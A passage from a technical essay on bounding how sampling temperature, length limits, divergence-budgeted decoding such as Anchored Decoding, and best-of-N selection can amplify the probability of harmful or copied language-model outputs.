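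Transferring an estimate the other way, from a cool test to a warmer deployment, is even harder. To move from temperature T₁ to T₂, we treat the distribution at T₁ as the base and T₂/T₁ as the new temperature. The bound on amplification for warming is (1/T₁ − 1/T₂) · R per token, where R is the logit range at T = 1. For a logit range of 26.7 nats, warming from 0.7 to 1.0 gives a bound of 11.4 nats per token. If all 10,000 answers sampled at T = 0.7 are harmless, the 99% upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer is 0.05%, which is only 7.5 nats below certainty. The resulting bound at T = 1.0 therefore exceeds 1 after a single token and tells us nothing about safety.

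### Testing again, fixing the temperature or shortening the output

The simplest remedy is to sample at the deployed temperature. To show with a 95% interval that a harm has probability below τ, an evaluator needs about 3.7/τ samples with no harmful output. An evaluator who samples at T = 1 instead has to show that P(S) is below τ · exp(−n · d), which takes exp(n · d) times as many samples. For 100 tokens of the three-token example at T = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1%, direct testing takes about 3,700 samples, while transferring an estimate from T = 1 takes about 225,000.

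Transfer is still useful when new samples are expensive to grade or the evaluator can no longer run the model. If the evaluator has kept the graded outputs and their log-ratios, reweighting can do better than the worst-case bound. Write ℓ(x) for the log-ratio of output x. Since P_T(x) = P(x) · exp(ℓ(x)),

P_T(S) = E[ f(x) · exp(ℓ(x)) ]

where the expectation is over outputs sampled at T = 1, and f(x) is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for others. The average over the stored samples estimates P_T(S) without bias. However, if none of them is harmful the estimate is zero, and if a few harmful outputs have very large log-ratios, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the sample happened to include them.

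New tests cover only the temperatures the evaluator runs them at, and an output can appear at a temperature between two tested ones, as in the earlier A/B example. An evaluator could test a series of temperatures and use the cooling bound to cover the gaps, but the temperatures would have to be very close together. For 100-token outputs and a vocabulary of 128,000, keeping the factor between neighbouring temperatures below e requires about 420 temperatures between 1 and 0.7.

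Alternatively, the evaluator can certify one model at a stated temperature, cutoff and length limit, and the operator can block any other setting. Each bound that Nazeri and colleagues report likewise applies to one prompt, model, temperature and top-k value. Blocking other settings doesn't reduce text quality at the certified one, but it stops users from raising the temperature when they want varied answers. This approach works only if the operator controls the sampler, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose any temperature.

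Shortening the outputs reduces n · d. The length limit has to include hidden reasoning. If users can ask the model to continue, the limit also has to cover the whole conversation, because ten linked replies of 100 tokens can be amplified as much as one reply of 1,000.

Sometimes the relevant length is shorter than the output. Nazeri and colleagues define harm so that once the beginning of an answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too. Under that definition, tokens after the first harmful point don't affect whether the output belongs to S. If Q_k is the base probability that an answer first becomes harmful at token k, then

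P_T(S) ≤ Σ_k exp(k · d) · Q_k

In the example with six rare tokens, every harmful output becomes harmful at the sixth token, so at T = 0.5 the bound is 4.9 in a million for outputs of any length.

### Spending a fixed budget during generation

A sampler can also enforce a total limit on divergence while it generates. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) does this to reduce the copying of copyrighted text. It uses a risky model, which is capable but may have memorised protected books, and a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The method tries to follow the risky model as closely as possible while keeping the whole output's divergence from the safe model within a budget of K nats.

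The user sets an average allowance of k nats per token and a maximum length, and K is their product. Generation then proceeds as follows:

1. Both models score the prompt. For each prompt token, the method computes the log of its probability under the risky model divided by its probability under the safe one. It averages the five largest positive values and subtracts the result from the budget. This "prefix debt" is large when the risky model seems to have memorised the prompt.
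2. At each step, both models compute a next-token distribution. The current allowance is k times the number of tokens so far, including the one about to be drawn, minus the debt and everything already spent. If this is negative, the allowance is zero.
3. If the KL divergence of the risky distribution from the safe one is within the allowance, the sampler uses the risky distribution unchanged. If the allowance is zero, it uses the safe distribution.
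4. Otherwise it uses a mixture proportional to p_safe^(1−β) · p_risky^β, and chooses β between 0 and 1 so that the KL divergence of the mixture from the safe distribution equals the allowance.
5. The sampler draws a token and adds the divergence at that step to the amount spent. Any unused allowance carries over.

For example, with k = 1.5 and a debt of 4 nats, the first two tokens come from the safe model. The third token has an allowance of 0.5 nats. If it uses 0.2 of that, the fourth has an allowance of 1.8 nats.

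By the chain rule, the KL divergence of the finished output distribution from the safe model is at most K. This limits an average, and its implications for a rare event are weak. Suppose S has probability ε under the safe model and q under the combined sampler. Sorting outputs into S and everything else cannot increase the divergence, which leads to

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/ε)

At k = 1.5 and 200 tokens, K is 300 nats. If the safe model gives each token of a memorised 200-token passage a probability of 5%, it gives the whole passage a probability ε of about e^(−600). The KL guarantee alone would allow the sampler to reproduce the passage half the time. A max-divergence guarantee with the same K would limit that probability to e^(−300), or about 10^(−130).

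The procedure is stricter than its KL guarantee because the budget applies along every path, not only on average. But unused budget carries over, which leaves room for copying. If the two models agree on the first 100 tokens and there is no prefix debt, the sampler accumulates 150 nats of unused budget. A memorised passage that uses 3 nats per token can then run for the remaining 100 tokens without the sampler intervening. He et al. found that copying tends to start early in the output, and the prefix debt addresses this.

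They also give a max-divergence version, which caps each token's probability at exp(allowance) times its probability under the safe model and scales up the remaining risky probabilities to compensate. They kept KL as the main version because courts judge infringement by substantial similarity, and they considered a worst-case criterion too restrictive for that standard. In their tests, the max-divergence version gave a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy.

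The measured protection was much stronger than these guarantees. When asked to continue the opening of Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*, the sampler produced the same copied text as the risky model at k = 15. At k = 10 it produced an original continuation, even though the formal budget for 100 tokens was 1,000 nats.

To measure the cost in quality, He and colleagues looked for the best results among settings that removed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. They paired Llama 3.1 70B with TinyComma 1.8B, a small safe model that they trained themselves. A language model graded the fluency of the text from 1 to 5, and factuality was the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported:

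| Method | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| TokenSwap, the best competing method for this pair | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

He et al. describe the method's fluency and factuality as close to those of the risky model, and generation was about 1.1 times slower. The method mainly loses knowledge that the safe model lacks. As k rose, the accuracy of biographies recovered quickly for well-known people and slowly for obscure ones. At k = 0.1 the sampler described the South Korean singer IU as an American man, and at k = 0.5 as a woman born in Los Angeles. At k = 1.0 it gave her nationality correctly.

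The method applies temperature scaling to both models before mixing them. The default was T = 0.7, so the guarantee is relative to the safe model at that temperature. Someone who has measured the safe model's harm rate only at T = 1 still has to account for the change in temperature.

### A budget for temperature itself

The same idea works with a single model if its base distribution is the reference and its tempered distribution is the one to follow. A mixture p^(1−β) · p_T^β is proportional to p^(1−β+β/T), which is the model at a temperature between T and 1. Enforcing the budget therefore means moving the temperature back towards 1 when the budget runs low.

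To get a max-divergence guarantee, the sampler can keep a running total L of the log-ratios of the tokens it has actually drawn. At each step it uses the temperature closest to T at which no token's log-ratio exceeds K − L. The total can then never pass K on any path, so for every set S and every length,

P*(S) ≤ exp(K) · P(S)

where P* is the distribution of the resulting outputs. Tokens that lose probability restore some of the budget. This is a large advantage over charging each step for its worst case, as the max-divergence version of Anchored Decoding does.

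With a budget of K = ln 100, or 4.6 nats, no harm can become more than 100 times as likely as at T = 1, so a harm with probability one in a million at T = 1 would have probability at most one in 10,000 in outputs of any length. In the three-token example with a target of T = 0.9, subtracting the worst-case log-ratio at every step would use up this budget after about 112 tokens. If the sampler subtracts the actual log-ratios instead, a normal approximation suggests that only about 11% of outputs would use up the budget within 1,000 tokens, and the rest would be sampled at T = 0.9 almost throughout.

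This result is derived mathematically, and its effect on real text is untested. Applying it requires access to the logits at every step. Raising the temperature is more restricted than lowering it because a single rare token can gain several nats of log-probability, but with a logit range of 26.7 nats, a full budget of 4.6 nats still allows T = 1.2.

### Harm already present at the reference temperature

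All these guarantees multiply a probability measured under some reference distribution, so they are only as good as that reference. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) separates two sources of risk, contamination and amplification, in a related setting. A system draws N answers, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer that scores highest under a reward model that predicts quality. Contamination consists of harmful answers that pass the filter, and selection amplifies it if the reward model tends to favour those answers.

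That amplification can be large. Suppose 1% of all answers are harmful, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. The system then returns a harmful answer 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500, so an estimate for single answers does not cover it. Selection can multiply any output's probability by at most N, because the chosen answer must be one of the N drawn. This adds ln N nats to the temperature bound.

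Wachi and colleagues then consider any selection rule that stays close to the filtered reference distribution. Let κ be the harmful share of that reference, and let C be the sum over outputs of the squared final probability divided by the reference probability. C is 1 when the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Their Theorem 5.1 states that the final harm probability differs from κ by at most

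√((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

This limit does not depend on N, but for rare harms it is much weaker than a max-divergence bound. If C = 2 and κ is one in a million, it allows a harm probability of about one in 1,000, while a max-divergence of ln 2 would allow only two in a million.

When C is 1, the difference is zero and the harm probability is exactly κ, so controlling divergence has removed all the amplification but left the contamination unchanged. Likewise, if a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of requests at T = 1, keeping it at T = 1 makes the log-ratio zero for every output, but the operator should still expect 1,000 harmful answers per million requests. In Anchored Decoding, a budget of zero gives the safe model itself, but He and colleagues note that even openly licensed data can contain protected passages, such as famous quotations in blog posts.

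The reference estimate can also be too low because the grader missed some of the harm. If a classifier flags one answer in a million at T = 1 but misses harmful answers that are ten times as common, the transferred bound covers only the flagged answers. The temperature change can increase the probability of the missed answers by the same factor, and nobody has measured their probability at T = 1.
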